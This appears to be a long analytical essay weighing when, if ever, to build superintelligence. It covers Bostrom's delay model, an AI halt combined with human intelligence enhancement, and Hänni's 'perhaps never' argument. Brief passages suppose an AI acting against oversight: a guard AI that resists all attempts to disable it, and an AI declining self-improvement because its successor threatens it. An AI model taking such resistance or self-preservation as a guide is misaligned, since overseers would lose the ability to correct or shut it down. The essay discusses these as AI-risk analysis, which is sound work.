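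| Yearly fall in risk | Present risk 20% | Present risk 50% | Present risk 80% | Present risk 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years | 5 years |

People should launch early if safety research is very fast, because they soon get most of its benefit. They should usually also launch early if it is very slow, because waiting gains them little. In this version of the model, the longest finite delay is 58 years, when the risk starts at 99% and falls by only 0.1% a year, and all the others are 36 years or less.

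Enhancement would not reduce the risk at a steady rate. Suppose that ordinary research achieves nothing for 45 years, and enhanced humans then bring the risk down to 10%. At Bostrom's death rate, about 32% of people alive today would still be alive by then. Waiting would give the average person about 436 expected years of life, so it would be better than launching now only if the present risk is above about 69%. If the wait were only 25 years, that threshold would be about 50%.

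An unreliable halt makes waiting less attractive. If a halt had a 1% chance of collapsing each year, and somebody launched at the original risk as soon as it collapsed, the break-even risk for the 45-year wait would rise from 69% to 74%. A 3% yearly chance would raise it to 83%. MIRI's leaders would still choose to wait, since they put the risk above 90%. Their critic who estimated a 35% chance of an AI takeover would not wait, at least if he cared only about the life expectancy of people alive today.

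These results depend heavily on how much people value years in the distant future. If they discount each future year by 3%, the centuries of extra life count for much less, and the break-even risk for a reliable 45-year halt falls from 69% to about 41%. The best delays Bostrom calculates also become much longer. For a present risk of 80% that falls by 1% a year, the best delay rises from 14 years to 76. But if life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, the best delay is 27 years.

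Bostrom's more elaborate model divides the wait into the time before anyone has a system capable of AGI and the time between having one and releasing it. He expects safety research to go fastest just after such a system exists, because researchers can then study it and use it in their work. Under most of his assumptions, people should pause for a few months or years before releasing it, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A supporter of enhancement would stop far earlier, before the period that Bostrom considers most productive. The disagreement depends on whether people could safely study such a system, which Yudkowsky doubts.

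*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pausing AI development early to do safety research with pausing later, when there are stronger models to study. In its model, safety knowledge keeps a fraction e^(−dΔF) of its value when AI capability rises by ΔF. If *d* is ln 2, half the value remains after one unit of progress and about 3% after five. This loss of value favours a later pause, particularly if researchers can learn more from stronger models. But knowledge gained early protects people through more of the development, and they have already faced some of the risks by the time a later pause begins. Because knowledge can lose value as AI advances, research on today's models during a long halt might be less useful than theory that still applies to much stronger ones, which is what Benson-Tilsen wants enhanced people to develop.

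Counting only people now alive also affects the result. Someone who cares about future generations has a much stronger reason to wait, because extinction would prevent all of them from existing. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on this view, even very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely. Among people alive today, the old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch, while a healthy child could wait for decades.

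### Other ways to save lives and become wiser

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky argues that humanity doesn't have to choose between gambling on superintelligence now and never having its benefits. He and Soares would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. But they think a superintelligence built in a rush would kill the same sick and dying people it was meant to save. They recommend ordinary medical research, AI limited to medicine, and preserving the brains of people who die in the meantime so that later doctors might revive them.

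The first two suggestions are reasonable, but brain preservation is much more speculative, since nobody has revived a preserved human brain. Bostrom agrees that better medicine would reduce the number of deaths caused by waiting. He calculates that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than ten years does now.

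One reader of his paper objected that it compares superintelligence with a world in which people have no hope of becoming wiser, more capable or better coordinated. People could get many of the benefits from less general technology, including AI that does not act on its own. Each gain in wisdom would also make them less likely to take a foolish gamble. Another reader suggested enhancing humans instead, perhaps indefinitely.

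Bostrom's model can represent better medicine, which lowers the death rate before launch, and wiser researchers, who could make the risk fall faster. But it has no separate term for people becoming better at deciding whether to launch at all, which is one of the main reasons for enhancing them. A society that misjudges the present risk will choose the wrong delay even if it uses his formula correctly.

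The objection is less comforting for someone who is 70 today. Even on an optimistic timetable, the first enhanced children would still be at school when that person reached 90. People of that age would have to rely mostly on ordinary medicine.

### Whether enhancement would make AI safer

Waiting would be worthwhile only if enhancement made AI less dangerous. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, one of Benson-Tilsen's arguments that it would uses the reversal test, which Bostrom and Toby Ord designed to expose bias towards the status quo. Under this test, anyone who thinks it would be bad both to raise and to lower some quantity should explain why its present value is the best one. Benson-Tilsen thinks that lower intelligence would not reduce the risk from AI and that the present level is unlikely to be the safest.

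The second claim is plausible, since human intelligence did not evolve to minimise the risk from AI. But if the present level of intelligence is not the safest, a safer level could be either higher or lower. The conclusion that people should become more intelligent therefore depends entirely on the first claim, which is doubtful.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) gives a reason to consider lower rather than higher intelligence. It argues that general intelligence is the only biological strategy that has led a species to threaten its own survival. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years and developed nearly all their ways of causing their own extinction in the last century. Horseshoe crabs have survived for 450 million years, through four mass extinctions, without creating any such threat.

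The horseshoe crab is a misleading comparison because it belongs to one of the few lineages that have survived so long. More than 99% of the species that ever lived are extinct, and almost none of them could foresee what would kill them. Humans can at least look for dangerous asteroids. The paper also compares having general intelligence with not having it, which is weak evidence about the effect of an extra 50 IQ points. Still, the comparison is a reason not to assume without argument that less intelligence would never have been safer, since a species that could not build computers would face no risk from AI.

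Benson-Tilsen's own view of alignment suggests that the risk may rise with intelligence at first and then fall. If aligning AGI takes more ability than building it, the danger is greatest when people can build AGI but cannot make it safe. He presumably thinks humanity is already at or near that stage. A small increase in intelligence could then bring AGI sooner while leaving people far from able to align it, whereas a large increase might make them able to. On this view, the worst programme would be one that began with modest gains and lost its funding before it achieved large ones.

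Small gains in intelligence might still help more than this suggests, because they increase the number of people above a high threshold by a larger factor than the number above a lower one. Suppose contributing to building AGI takes an IQ three standard deviations above average, and contributing to aligning it takes five. If the whole population gained 7 IQ points, the number of people above the lower threshold would grow about fourfold, and the number above the higher one about tenfold. The thresholds are invented, but the pattern follows from the normal distribution. The gain would help only if enough of the people above the higher threshold chose to work on alignment, since they could build AGI too.

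### Whether gifted people would build AGI

Benson-Tilsen accepts that the main objection to enhancement has some merit. If many gifted people now work on making AI more capable, enhancement could produce many more of them. He answers that this use of talent is a serious fault in society, and that people may need more intelligence to correct it. That could be true, but the added intelligence might also go first to AI companies, which can pay for it.

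He also doubts the sincerity of some people who make the objection. He thinks that if they believed society reliably turned greater ability to bad ends, they should be spending all their time trying to find out why. This is unfair, because a person can sincerely doubt that a policy will work without giving up their career to study the reason.

His better argument is that intelligence helps good projects more than harmful ones. Someone trying to build AGI without caring about the result can fail repeatedly and learn from each failure until an attempt works. Someone trying to build a safe one has to understand it beforehand, because safety, like some other good outcomes, is a narrow target. Extra insight should therefore help the second person more. But the careful builder loses if the careless one succeeds first, so enhancement has to help careful builders more and also help them early enough.

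Benson-Tilsen also expects smarter research leaders to stop because they would see the danger more vividly, like a patient who pulls away from a needle after learning that it was just used on someone with HIV. He thinks today's researchers would find it harder to keep up their morale if many people who were obviously smarter and better informed than they are said that AGI must not be built.

Today's AI leaders give this argument little support. Persuasion quotes Sam Altman calling OpenAI "before anything else … a superintelligence research company", although he has repeatedly described superhuman machine intelligence as the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei has warned that misaligned agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within six to twelve months, yet he considers a pause undesirable. Both men understand the danger well enough to describe it.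 They continue partly because each expects others to continue if he stops, and a more intelligent person in the same position might reach the same conclusion. Benson-Tilsen could reply that if they understood the danger more deeply, they would put the risk much higher.

Abundance might weaken the motive to build AGI. Benson-Tilsen argues that it would reduce the need for AI-made cures and make the gamble of building AGI harder to justify in public. He suspects that some gifted children end up in AI because other children bully them or school stifles them, and they want an ambitious project that needs nobody's permission. He does not know whether this describes 4% or 40% of such researchers. In a richer society with more gifted children, these children would have more friends like themselves and might prefer to do science together. Such a society would also have more resources to monitor AI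 research and negotiate treaties.

Amodei's history offers some support for the first part of this. He began as a biologist and turned to AI hoping to speed up medicine, after his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A world with many more brilliant biologists might have kept him in biology. But abundance would not remove the rivalry between the United States and China, or the profits from AI. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November. Companies in some of the richest societies in history are building the most capable AI, so wealth alone has not removed the motive to build it so far.

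Enhanced people could also make the halt more or less likely to last. They might design better inspections, or find training methods so efficient that inspections no longer worked. Suppose a 45-year halt has a 1% chance of collapsing each year for the first 25 years, until the first enhanced adults begin work. If they left the yearly risk unchanged, the halt would have a 64% chance of lasting all 45 years. That chance would fall to 42% if they raised the yearly risk to 3%, and rise to 74% if they lowered it to 0.25%.

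### Wei Dai's request for a list of risks

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about the philosophical problems of AI, asked Benson-Tilsen whether he had written down the potential risks of trying to amplify human intelligence. Benson-Tilsen pointed to his survey's discussion of value drift, which he said was not very deep, and to a broad list of the dangers of engineering eggs, sperm and embryos, some of which also apply to other methods. His *HIA and X-risk part 1* covers only the reasons to expect enhancement to help. He says later parts, if he writes them, will examine how it might make things worse.

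A list of risks like the one Wei Dai requested would be useful because different risks call for different precautions. To guard against enhanced people joining AI companies, a government should secure the halt on AI before it funds enhancement on a large scale. It should commit the money for several decades at the start if the danger is an unfinished programme that produces only modest gains. A halt on AI would not protect against a gifted person who used the biological knowledge behind enhancement to make a weapon.

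Wei Dai also suggested work that would help both with aligning AI and with preventing people from making catastrophic mistakes with the powers AI would give them if it did not take over. His suggestions included human intelligence amplification and a pause or slowdown in AI. A pause or slowdown would give people more time to study both problems and to become more intelligent. He also suggested making AI systems better at philosophy, so that they could assist with the philosophical parts of alignment and help people use their new powers wisely.

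## The claim that the right moment may never come

A halt gives people time to become wiser, and supporters of enhancing humans first expect them to spend some of that time writing an adequate plan for superintelligence. Hänni thinks it may always be better for them to keep improving themselves.

### What Hänni claims

The claim comes from *An Advent of Thought*, a series of eight notes by Hänni (2025). In the seventh, *alignment is infinite*, he distinguishes small alignment problems, which people can solve, from a big one that nobody will ever finish. One small problem is to create something that is more intelligent than present-day humanity and safe to create. He says humanity will do this by next year, just by learning more. The big problem is to make things go well while minds keep getting better at thinking forever.

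Hänni calls a problem infinite if people will always have more left to do on it than they have already done. His main example is mathematics. He thinks the big alignment problem is infinite too, because new ways of thinking raise difficulties that people can hardly study in advance. Even a bright person in 1900 could hardly have foreseen the internet and worked out how to manage it. Mathematicians were using the axiomatic method by Euclid's time, but Kurt Gödel and his contemporaries discovered some of the most important facts about it two thousand years later.

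Hänni then asks what a book from the future could help people do. A text of 100,000 words could probably end the present danger from AI, for example by persuading everyone to be more careful. Another could probably contain the source code of a guard, an alien AI somewhat more intelligent than people. For a century, the guard would destroy any AGI that anyone built and resist all attempts to disable it, and then it would destroy itself. A harder request is a textbook that teaches people enough to design such a guard themselves. Hänni guesses that this textbook is possible, but he is very unsure whether people will ever be in a position to write it. He finds it plausible that there will be "no future point" at which people should carry out a plan of this kind of their own rather than continue to become more intelligent.

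He thinks it likely that building an AI to watch over humanity permanently, and always stay ahead of it, will never be a good idea. He claims only that this may be true of a machine with one limited task.

Hänni says he typically gives the individual claims in his notes a probability of at least 85%, although he worries that he is wrong about all of them. He does not extend that confidence to the claim that the right moment may never come. He planned six more notes on why humanity should grow more intelligent indefinitely, but had not published them when the first eight appeared in March 2025. His later reply to Millidge, *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, defends human enhancement "for at least the next 100 years" and leaves the case for continuing forever to a footnote.

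### The argument in four premises

Hänni has not set the argument out formally. Put together from his notes, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Whoever designs a new mind has to do it from their own limited point of view.
2. For such a designer, building a new mind largely from scratch is riskier than making a modest improvement to themselves.
3. This remains true however intelligent the designer becomes.
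4. Self-improvement can eventually provide whatever people wanted the new mind for.

If all four are true, people at any level seem to have a good reason to improve themselves once more instead of building the new mind.

Hänni supports the second premise with an analogy in which a person has to replace themselves with a more intelligent agent. The agent could be the same person after a course in linear algebra, the same person after gene therapy that changed a single variant to one that helps adults learn, or a novel mind that the person had created from scratch with some training procedure. Hänni thinks the third option is massively worse if the person cares about whether the resulting agent has a good life, and he likens choosing it to suicide. The person represents humanity, the first two options represent enhancement, and the third represents building superintelligence.

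The comparison assumes that the new mind replaces the old one. People who build an AI do not have to disappear, any more than parents do when they have a child, so a supporter of superintelligence could reject the analogy. Hänni would answer that a separate mind more capable than humanity will in practice end up deciding what happens. That is a prediction about power, which the comparison does not support.

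Hänni also limits the comparison to people whose understanding of how to make minds falls within some range, and he says he does not know where the range ends. The second premise supports waiting within that range, but it supports waiting forever only if the range has no upper end, which is the third premise.

### Why the difficulty might persist

One reason to accept the third premise is that superintelligence is defined relative to human ability, so the standard rises as humans improve. Suppose that enhanced people in 2100 can fully understand a machine that would have baffled everyone in 2026. They could probably build it safely, but they would have much less use for it. They might still want a machine as far above them as the first one was above people in 2026.

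AI systems could face the same difficulty. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most AIs able to improve themselves would have very good reasons not to, because an improved AI would threaten its unimproved original in the same way that AI more intelligent than humans threatens humans. If this is right, greater intelligence does not remove the danger of creating something more intelligent than oneself. But the argument also poses a problem for Hänni, because it implies that self-improvement is dangerous. He has to explain why an enhanced generation threatens its parents less than an improved AI threatens the version before it. He answers that the changes would be small and that the generations would share values, families and institutions.

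The premise would fail if people could find a theory that covered minds much more capable than their own. Mathematicians prove facts about all whole numbers without checking each one, and a theory of minds might be general in a similar way. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a similar argument in a comment on *An Advent of Thought*. He accepts that there is no end of mathematics to learn or of useful strategies for thinking. But the human genome builds a finite learning algorithm that can discover them all, and Byrnes thinks people could understand why such an algorithm works without predicting everything it will learn.

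Byrnes expects Hänni to reply that there is no single best learning algorithm. Byrnes doesn't think this matters, because many versions would work. Nobody found the ideal settings for AlphaZero, the system that taught itself to play chess and Go, and it still became far better than any human. Halving the 40 million practice games it needed, through ideal settings, would have saved about 12 hours of training.

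This is a good argument that people could understand how a superintelligence learns, but it is less convincing about what the superintelligence would want. AlphaZero's designers could write down the rules for winning, so a poor choice of settings only wasted time. A poor choice that changed what a superintelligence cared about could be catastrophic. Byrnes's point still weakens the third premise, because it shows that an endless supply of things to learn does not by itself rule out a finite theory of the learner. Hänni would need a separate argument that no such theory could cover a mind's aims.

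### When "never" would be the best answer

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. One modest improvement may be much safer than building a new mind, but people who never build a new mind have to survive an endless series of improvements. The right comparison is between the risk of the plan and the combined risk of all those improvements.

Let *k* be the number of rounds of self-improvement that people have completed, starting from 0 today. Let *f*(*k*) be the chance that the plan ends in catastrophe if people carry it out at level *k*, and let *q*(*k*) be the chance that the next round of self-improvement does. If people only ever continue improving themselves from level *k*, their total remaining chance of catastrophe is

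R(k) = 1 − (1 − q(k)) × (1 − q(k+1)) × (1 − q(k+2)) × …

Assume for now that success is equally good however people reach it and however long it takes. Then carrying out the plan at level *k* is better than never carrying it out if *f*(*k*) < *R*(*k*). "Never" is the best policy only if *f*(*k*) ≥ *R*(*k*) at every level.

In an example with invented numbers, the first round of self-improvement carries a 2% risk and each later round carries nine tenths of the risk of the one before, so *q*(*k*) = 0.02 × 0.9^*k*. The plan has an 80% chance of failure today, and that chance halves with each round, so *f*(*k*) = 0.8 × 0.5^*k*.

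| Level | Plan fails if carried out here, f(k) | Remaining risk of only continuing, R(k) | Total risk from today if people wait for this level and then build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 18.2% | 80% |
| 2 | 20% | 15.0% | 23.0% |
| 3 | 10% | 13.6% | 14.8% |
| 4 | 5% | 12.3% | 11.4% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 10.23% |
| 6 | 1.25% | 10.1% | 10.15% |
| 8 | 0.3% | 8.3% | 11.1% |

Building becomes better than never building at level 3, but that is still too early. Another round is worthwhile as long as it lowers *f* by more than, roughly, the risk of the round itself, and the next few rounds do. Going from level 5 to level 6 lowers *f* by 1.25 percentage points and carries a risk of 1.18%, so it is barely worthwhile. The next round would lower *f* by only 0.63 points and carry a risk of 1.06%. The best level at which to build is therefore level 6, where the total risk is about 10%, compared with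 18% for never building.

If the plan's chance of failure never fell below 25%, the right moment would never come, because the risk of continuing is at most 18.2%. A much lower floor could have the same effect. Suppose *f* starts at 80% and each round halves its distance from a floor of 10%. *R* also falls, and *f* never drops below *R*, so never building is still the best choice, though only by a small margin. With a floor of 5%, the best choice is again to build at level 6.

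The perhaps-never claim therefore requires superintelligence to carry some danger that no increase in the designers' ability can remove, and the risks from self-improvement to fall quickly toward zero. The remaining danger need not be extreme. Hänni gives reasons to expect such a danger but doesn't estimate it or the risks from self-improvement. He puts the chance that humanity will have a worthwhile future lasting at least ten billion "subjective years" at one in a million or more, but this lower bound is far too weak to show that *R* is small.

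The assumption that success is equally good either way also matters. Let *v* be the value of a future of successful self-improvement, as a proportion of the value of a future with a successful superintelligence. Building at level *k* is then better than never building if

1 − f(k) > v × (1 − R(k)).

In the example with a 25% floor, the plan reaches that floor at level 2. Someone should build superintelligence at that level if they think a future of enhancement alone is worth less than about 88% as much as one with superintelligence. In the main example, someone who thinks the human future is worth at least 10% more should never build, even though building would be safer. Hänni clearly values a human future more highly, so he could accept never building given risk estimates that would lead other people to build. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what a good future would contain,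 which better risk forecasts would not resolve.

### Risks that do not fade

The case for "never" fails if each round of self-improvement carries the same risk. With a constant risk of 0.1% per round, people would have a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds and less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000. Over an endless series of rounds, *R* is 1, so any plan with some chance of success is better than never carrying one out. Waiting could still be better than acting at once. If the plan's chance of failure started at 80% and halved with each round, as before, the best moment to carry it out would be level 9.

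*What is existential security* points out that even a very low yearly risk of irreversible catastrophe practically guarantees one eventually if the risk never falls. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) is partly about how to avoid that outcome. Ord wants humanity to reach *existential security*, a condition in which the risk is low and stays low.

The risk also has to fall fast enough. *R* stays below 1 only if the step risks add up to a finite total. If the risk were 2% in the first round, 1% in the second, two thirds of a percent in the third, and so on, it would fall towards zero, but the total would still grow without limit, so *R* would be 1. However, the total would grow so slowly that the chance of a catastrophe in the first million rounds would be only about 25%. For a civilisation that expects to last a finite time, this is very different from a constant risk, even though *R*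 is 1 in both cases.

Hänni thinks people will meet genuinely new challenges as long as they keep getting better at thinking, and that they often cannot prepare for them far in advance. This makes it harder to write a plan for superintelligence in one go, but it also somewhat weakens his argument, because it is a reason to doubt that each round of self-improvement will be safer than the last. He could reply that people will also be more capable when they meet each challenge, but he does not establish in his notes whether their ability would grow faster than the dangers.

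The same difficulty applies to a superintelligence, which would probably continue to improve. Hänni thinks a permanent AI guardian would have to work on alignment for as long as it kept becoming more intelligent. Its later mistakes belong in *f*(*k*) because they result from carrying out the plan. If every round of improvement carried a constant risk for humans and AI alike, *f* would be 1 as well, and handing the work to an AI would not prevent eventual disaster. People would then have to ask which future would probably last longer. A civilisation lasts 1,000 rounds on average if the risk is 0.1% per round, and 2,000 if the risk is half that.

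A constant risk therefore supports building a superintelligence only if it could do something that enhanced people could not, such as stop improving itself or make each improvement much more safely. Salib gives a reason to think that an AI might choose to stop. But people can stop too, and if they halted both AI development and their own enhancement at level 6, they would avoid all later rounds. Hänni doubts they would want to, because he expects almost any set of values to favour becoming more capable to solve problems and carry on projects.

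### If enhancement reaches a ceiling

Hänni accepts that biological enhancement has limits. Such a limit would mainly cast doubt on the fourth premise, that self-improvement can provide what people wanted from the new mind. A limit could also strengthen the case for caution about the plan. If people could not get past level 2 in the example, the plan would still have a 20% chance of failure, and they could not reduce that chance by enhancing themselves again.

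But a ceiling on enhancement would also limit how good life could get without superintelligence. Suppose that enhancement ended at level 4, where the plan fails 5% of the time, and that people who stayed there faced no further risk. They should still build superintelligence if life at the ceiling was worth less than 95% of what it could give them. A society that had cured most diseases might reasonably stay at the ceiling, but one that was still losing millions of people a year to a disease it could not understand would have much more reason to take the risk.

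In a comment on another writer's AI forecasts, Hänni says that probably no system could come close to a limit on any rich thinking skill. People could improve such skills through genes, new mathematics, brain implants or uploading.

This answer is plausible for humanity's collective knowledge, since mathematicians have made enormous progress with much the same brains as their ancestors. It is less reassuring about how much one person can hold in mind. If important ideas became too complicated for any biological brain, people would have to rely on uploads or machines to understand them. A biological limit that lasted for decades would not disprove a claim about forever, but a society that had already waited two generations would be tempted to build the AI anyway.

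### Whether self-improvement becomes the building of new minds

People who improved themselves for long enough would have little in common with humans today. Hänni welcomes this. In *kh's Shortform*, Hänni imagines people who have spent a million years growing into "galaxy-beings". Videos of their world and of one run by alien AIs would both look meaningless to us, so Hänni asks why anyone today should prefer the galaxy-beings' world.

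Hänni answers that the two worlds would differ in how they came about. The galaxy-beings would have continued some present human projects, such as research, teaching and friendship. More importantly, people would have made each decision along the way for reasons that seemed good to them. A fair judge would have to go back through those decisions in order, hear the arguments and perhaps try the experiences that led to them. He thinks this could take the judge a million years. He does not claim that the judge would have to approve at the end. He says that someone who had developed separately for so long might well conclude that the galaxy-beings had gone badly wrong.

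His defence of self-improvement thus depends on its small steps. However, dividing a large change into small ones does not always make it safer. Suppose that changing directly into a very different mind carries a 50% risk, and that people could make the same change in ten equal steps. If risk is proportional to the size of a step, each step carries a 5% risk and all ten together carry about 40%, only slightly less than the direct change. If risk grows with the square of the size, each step carries 0.5% and all ten together carry less than 5%.

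Small steps therefore help a great deal only if doubling the size of a change much more than doubles its danger. This is reasonable to expect when people can notice and correct a mistake before the next step, but doubtful when a fault stays hidden, as a slow change in values might. Hänni's premise that values vary smoothly with a mind's make-up is compatible with danger growing this quickly or more slowly.

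The line between the two courses could also become hard to draw. Hänni compares four ways of gaining the same amount of ability:

- doing algebraic geometry
- inventing probability theory and starting to use it
- connecting artificial neurons to a brain and training them to help with mathematics
- making an AI in the hope that it will do advanced mathematics for its makers

He thinks some of the methods are probably safer than others, and that people can partly judge which in advance. But a person could begin with the third method and add more artificial neurons every year until they did 99% of her thinking. By then, whatever trained the neurons would matter far more than what was left of her original brain, and she would have used self-improvement to build something very like an AI.

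This creates a risk that the claim that the right moment may never come becomes true by definition. If a new mind turned out well, defenders of the claim could say that it had been a continuation of humanity, and if it turned out badly, that it had been a separate artefact. People would have to decide beforehand what counts as separate to avoid this. Hänni's description offers two tests: whether the designers make the mind largely from scratch, and whether it stands outside human life and manages it. A person receiving artificial neurons would not count as separate under the second test for a long time, since she would still be living her own life, but each new batch would bring her closer to counting as separate under the first.

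He can imagine some exceptions, such as a very unhuman system, perhaps slightly more capable than people overall, that wanted to befriend humans and grow more intelligent with them, and might eventually merge with them. He considers this very unlikely on the present course. He also doubts that a group of faster-developing humans would make good guardians for slower ones, although he thinks the result would probably be much better than with an uncontrolled AI. He therefore objects partly to guardianship itself, whether by AI or by other humans.

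### Continuing is also a plan

Halting AI development indefinitely while humans keep enhancing their intelligence is also a plan made by present-day humans. It is more ambitious than most plans, because it would have to work for centuries under conditions nobody can foresee. If people understand too little to trust their plans for superintelligence, it is not obvious why they should trust this one.

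The objection is serious, although there is no formal contradiction, since the perhaps-never claim concerns only plans to create superintelligence. In the model, *R*(*k*) has to include every way that the halt and the enhancement programme could fail. Suppose that each round takes a generation of 25 years and that the halt has a 0.1% chance of collapsing each year, or 2.5% each round. If a collapse usually led to catastrophe, this risk would exceed the 2% assumed for the first round, and it would have to fall in later rounds for *R* to stay below 1. The low figure of 18% therefore applies to a world that has already made its halt extremely secure.

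Hänni's best reply is that continuing does not require a fixed plan. He rejects the idea that people could write a textbook on how to become more intelligent and then simply follow it. Each generation would have to write new textbooks, and it could change direction, since he wants people to remain free to reconsider superintelligence together. Similarly, a person who decides each spring whether to move house does not need a fifty-year plan, even if she never moves.

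One more round of self-improvement has the real advantage that people can still build superintelligence afterwards, whereas building it may leave them no further choices. People could put off building it forever without any generation deciding never to build it. Each generation would only have to decide that now was not the time, with a better idea of *f* and *R* than the generation before.

This flexibility has limits. A society can abandon a policy of enhancement, but the people it has produced will remain, and the society cannot easily return to its earlier values. The halt also has to bind everyone, including states and companies that would decide differently. A generation free to reconsider the halt would also be free to lift it by mistake. People might want to prevent this by making the halt very hard to lift, but they would then be trusting their own judgement over that of their more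 intelligent descendants.

Hänni compares humanity with an individual, who seems able to develop carefully for a long time without accidentally killing herself. He thinks society needs some equivalent of whatever makes this possible. The comparison is somewhat encouraging, but society consists of millions of competing people, any of whom might carry out the dangerous experiment alone. Society's equivalent would have to be a set of institutions, which humans would have to design at their present level of intelligence.

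### Two rivals with an endpoint

In other proposals, people also think for a very long time, but are meant to reach a decision. In *The Precipice*, Ord divides humanity's future into three stages. People first reach existential security, then carry out a "long reflection" to work out what is really of value, and finally act on the answer. According to *Long reflection*, the philosopher William MacAskill suggested it might last a million years. Oxford's Global Priorities Institute suggested perhaps tens of thousands of years, possibly aided by improved cognitive ability.

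In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence could do much of this work instead. It would estimate what humanity would want if people knew more, reasoned faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had spent longer growing up together. It would then act where those wishes coincided. He called this *coherent extrapolated volition*.

| Proposal | Who does the thinking | When people commit themselves |
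|---|---|---|
| Long reflection | Humans, perhaps enhanced | After a very long but finite time |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | A superintelligence that models humans | When they switch it on |
| Enhancing indefinitely | Ever more capable humans | Possibly never |

Hänni, in *thinking (ever better) will continue*, thinks it would be "profoundly weird" for history to consist of a period of working things out followed by a period of acting on the results. He doesn't expect the important questions to run out. He expects thinking to be most of what advanced minds do and enjoy, so they would have little reason to finish it and move on. In his view, a long reflection that made progress would change the people doing it so much that it would be nearly the same as self-improvement. He allows that a burst of growth in intelligence might be followed by a long era of slower growth.

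This is a fair objection to a reflection that has to settle all of ethics, but Ord needs less than that. People often make irreversible decisions well without answering every relevant question. A couple can decide to have a child without a complete theory of parenthood. A long reflection could end when people knew enough to avoid a terrible mistake. Similarly, the rule in the model is to act when waiting longer would do more harm than good. Hänni would have to show that this point never arrives for superintelligence, which doesn't follow from an endless supply of interesting questions.

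A long reflection would face practical problems much like those of a lasting halt. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, asks whether humanity could reach such a period, sustain it, and use it to discover the best future. A reflection of a million years would last 40,000 generations. Even if the risk of catastrophe were only one in 100,000 per generation, the chance of a catastrophe before the end would be about a third. This is a good reason not to take the longest figures literally. According to *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord did not intend the idea as a very precise proposal.

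It is also unclear where superintelligence fits into Ord's stages. One reader of his book wondered why people would need a long reflection once they had an aligned AGI, which could help them reflect much faster. Ord's proposal is compatible with building superintelligence early, to help with the reflection, or late, after people have concluded that building it is wise. Only the second version is an alternative to the claim that the right moment may never come, because people would wait until they had good reason to build it.

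Coherent extrapolated volition would avoid the wait. In the model, people at level 0 would try to obtain the judgement they would have at a much higher level. But they would have to build the machine with their present understanding, so its chance of failure would be *f*(0), the highest in the example. Yudkowsky no longer recommends trying this first, and in *AGI Ruin* he considers it unworkable for a first AGI because the target is far too complicated.

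Hänni expects that if many copies of a person reflected in isolation, each would find the others' conclusions silly. An AI that extrapolated people's wishes could therefore get different answers depending on which arguments it let them hear first. Yudkowsky partly addresses this by specifying the wishes people would have if they had grown up together, and under his proposal the AI would not act where those wishes conflicted. But if they conflicted on most important questions, the AI would do very little, and people would have risked building it for little benefit.

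Both proposals could also lead to Hänni's conclusion. People who reflected for ten thousand years might decide to go on growing more intelligent and never build a separate mind. A superintelligence that extrapolated humanity's wishes might find that people wanted the same thing, and then switch itself off. People could reach this answer through the long reflection without building a superintelligence, but coherent extrapolated volition requires one that already works.
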